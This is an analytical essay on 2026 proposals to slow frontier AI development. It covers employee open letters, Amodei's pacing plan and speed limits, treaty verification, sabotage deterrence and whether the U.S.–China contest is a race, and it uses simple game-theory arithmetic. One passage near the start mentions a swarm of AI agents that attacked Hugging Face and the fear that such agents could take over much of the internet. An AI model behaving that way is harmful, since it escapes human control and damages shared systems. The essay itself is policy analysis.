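On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case this becomes necessary. More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement did not define the tools. OpenAI supported it but placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". Mowshowitz argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* for preparing early, because companies and governments that wait until they need to coordinate will be too late or have to use much worse methods.

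Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down at once. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He did not want to stop training. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, with outsiders confirming that they had, and thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

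1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

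Amodei attached a condition to the middle step. As Bauschard (2026) reports it in *The Race to What?*, democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

The condition makes sense in the game. If a modest delay changes the chance of leading by 5 percentage points instead of 20, a state that relaxes its rules gains only 5 and loses 10, so it should enforce them regardless of what its rival does. This holds as long as the change is below 10 points. A country with a comfortable lead can therefore take some safety measures on its own without ending up worse off, and Bessent's argument fails for short delays.

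It is less clear how long the lead would last. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposed a law with a "speed limit" on AI that builds AI. Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help make the next one. Anthropic already runs a 14-day version, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026). Unlike delays before public release, these waits can add up, because each one delays the start of the next model. Three waits would total 180 to 270 days, about as long as the six to nine months that David Sacks estimated in June for the American lead. The real loss would be smaller, since people and older models would keep working during the waits. But a developer that follows the rule for several generations could use up the lead, and under Amodei's own condition it should then stop waiting.

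Amodei would protect the lead with tighter controls on chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He is less happy with Anthropic's broader strategy of leading the field so that its good practices spread, because this strategy also encourages rivals to race towards more powerful AI.

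David Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives, objects to who would be in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that Anthropic is ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public, so it would gain a lot from rules that favor the leader. Amodei compared his evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf answers that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. In the game, an evaluator who can report a violation but not punish it deters relaxing only through embarrassment. In his November essay, Amodei partly meets this objection by asking Congress for mandatory testing and evaluators.

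Legislation would also help with the race between American companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma. Unlike countries, companies are subject to a government that could add the missing penalty for defecting.

Internationally, the debate is about how to get China to cooperate. According to the economics blog Noahpinion, Beijing is more likely to do so if American capabilities are comfortably ahead. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) think China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to use the threat of "throttling" to get a deal that restrains both countries. They had called collaboration the rational response to Chinese progress in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*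 (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), and their later proposal has the same goal but uses a threat to reach it.

A threat of this kind is a penalty that Washington would drop in return for restraint. Jervis cautions that the other side can refuse unless a breakdown is its worst outcome, and that the threat may convince it that the state making the threat is an aggressor. China has not given way under existing export controls, so offering it some chips in return for restraint, as a Basel-style deal would require, might work better.

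### A treaty that each side can check

Other researchers want a binding treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a full draft. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs, tracks AI chips and stops research towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. People could keep using today's AI. The MIRI researchers call many of their numerical limits guesses and expect governments to revise them. They suggest leaving such details out of the main text, as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty left inspection arrangements to later agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

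A treaty can penalize cheating, and it can turn one decision into a series, so that a state that relaxes today faces a rival that relaxes tomorrow. Suppose the original game repeats, and each state enforces until it catches the other relaxing, after which both relax for good. A state that cheats gains 10 once and, if caught, loses 20 in every later round. If inspectors always catch cheating by the next round, a state can't expect to gain from it overall as long as each round has at least a one-in-three chance of being followed by another. That chance must be at least one-half if inspectors catch half of all violations, and at least two-thirds if they catch a quarter.

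Oye (1985) argues in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that states can reward cooperation only if they can tell it apart from cheating. Jervis adds that they can break a large deal into small steps, so that a state gains little by cheating on any one step and its partner loses little. An AI agreement could start with a short delay before both countries' next large training runs, then lengthen it if the compliance checks worked.

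It is still uncertain whether the checks would work. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) described six largely independent approaches, involving security features built into AI chips, separate devices that monitor the chips, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. They thought that states could eventually use these to verify rules on large-scale AI, but that many of the technologies had yet to be built or tested against a determined cheat. Three independent checks that each catch a violation 30 per cent of the time would together catch it about two-thirds of the time. But these approaches only cover large computing sites. If better methods let developers build dangerous models with few chips, inspectors could count chips accurately and still miss the models.

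Outside evaluators of the kind Amodei proposes could provide part of the system, since they see how a company trains its models as well as what it releases. An American evaluator alone would not satisfy Beijing, and a Chinese one in an American laboratory would alarm the company and the Pentagon. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes an international body with wider legitimacy, which would work with the United Nations and could certify or restrict the most dangerous systems. The institute also rightly wants the checks to work during periods of rivalry and low trust, but the White House has already rejected a body with the power to restrict American models.

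*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the best-known case for a ban. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) breaks down that case and finds two claims argued much less fully than the rest: that a treaty is the best way to avert catastrophe, and that governments must adopt it now. Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, because of AI's benefits and because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Supporters of a treaty can answer that a verified ban would also stop those states, and that nobody will develop good verification if governments treat a treaty as impossible.

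Countries outside the treaty would be a problem. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component* quotes a draft article that requires members to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" to prevent such development in countries that have not joined. Depending on what counts as reasonable, these measures could include trade restrictions or something close to war.

### Threatening sabotage

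Some strategists would rely on threats without waiting for a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that any great power would sabotage a rival's bid for overwhelming AI dominance before it could succeed. They called the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and thought it already described the world fairly well. They wanted governments to make the threat clearer and more stable, while keeping AI from terrorists and staying competitive.

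This approach is attractive because neither side needs to trust the other or sign anything. In the game, the threat reduces V because a lead is worth less if a rival will wreck it. With the other numbers unchanged, a state no longer gains by relaxing once V falls below 50.

But under this threat, a state that got too far ahead would be a target even if it had taken every precaution, while two careless states that stayed level would not. Deterrence of this kind could prevent a dash for dominance without making either side's models safer.

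Each side must also know roughly what the other is doing, but secret progress inside a data centre is harder to see than a missile test. A government that misjudged a rival might attack a harmless project. If the standoff kept both states from relaxing but carried a 1 per cent chance of a war in which each lost 2,000, each state's expected loss from war would be 20, the same as in an unrestrained race. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AI that matches humans in every area, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

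Hendrycks and his co-authors reasonably reply that governments can already sabotage each other's projects, so the danger exists whether or not anyone writes a strategy for it. Agreeing in advance on what would provoke a response might prevent a mistake. That argument supports talks about red lines more than reliance on sabotage. Support for using force also extends beyond these three authors. The News International reports that Yudkowsky would accept a risk of nuclear conflict to prevent unchecked AI training abroad.

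### Is it a race?

All four proposals accept that the United States and China are racing, or at least that their governments believe so. Several critics think "race" is the wrong word and that using it makes matters worse. Bauschard questions what it means to lead, since one country might have the best model while the other has more robots, more factories that use AI and more engineers. He thinks a specific gap should count only if it changes what one side can do to the other. He also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by treating AI as something that may escape human control in general, but as an obedient weapon when he discusses China.

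Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes the idea that the winner takes all. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, were Chinese, and the favourite model on a popular coding tool changed almost every month in 2025. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the belief that whoever first reaches human-level AI wins. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions whether the contest will be decided in a short window. It notes that in early 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and that Anthropic later presented 2028 as the year that matters.

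In the game, a smaller V or q reduces the temptation to relax. The length of the contest matters as much. Leaders who expect one decisive finish see little chance of another round, so they have little reason to keep a bargain for the sake of future cooperation. A government that talks about a single race to dominance also gives its rival a reason to believe in one, and both may then act on a higher V than either would have reached alone.

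Anthropic argues the opposite, that democracies must lead to shape the rules and norms for AI. Amodei adds that if China led, it could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard accepts that the United States needs competitive AI for its defence and can't simply stop while China continues. The moving dates are not good evidence against a decisive period, since Amodei reported in September that progress had become drastically faster since the summer. If AI soon does most of the work of building better AI, a lead of a few months could become much more valuable than past leads.

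AI would still not be safe if people stopped describing its development as a race. If strong models are becoming ordinary goods, as the Asia Society suggests, more countries and companies will be able to build dangerous ones. Armstrong and colleagues found that additional teams usually increase the risk, and a deal between Washington and Beijing would cover a smaller share of those teams.
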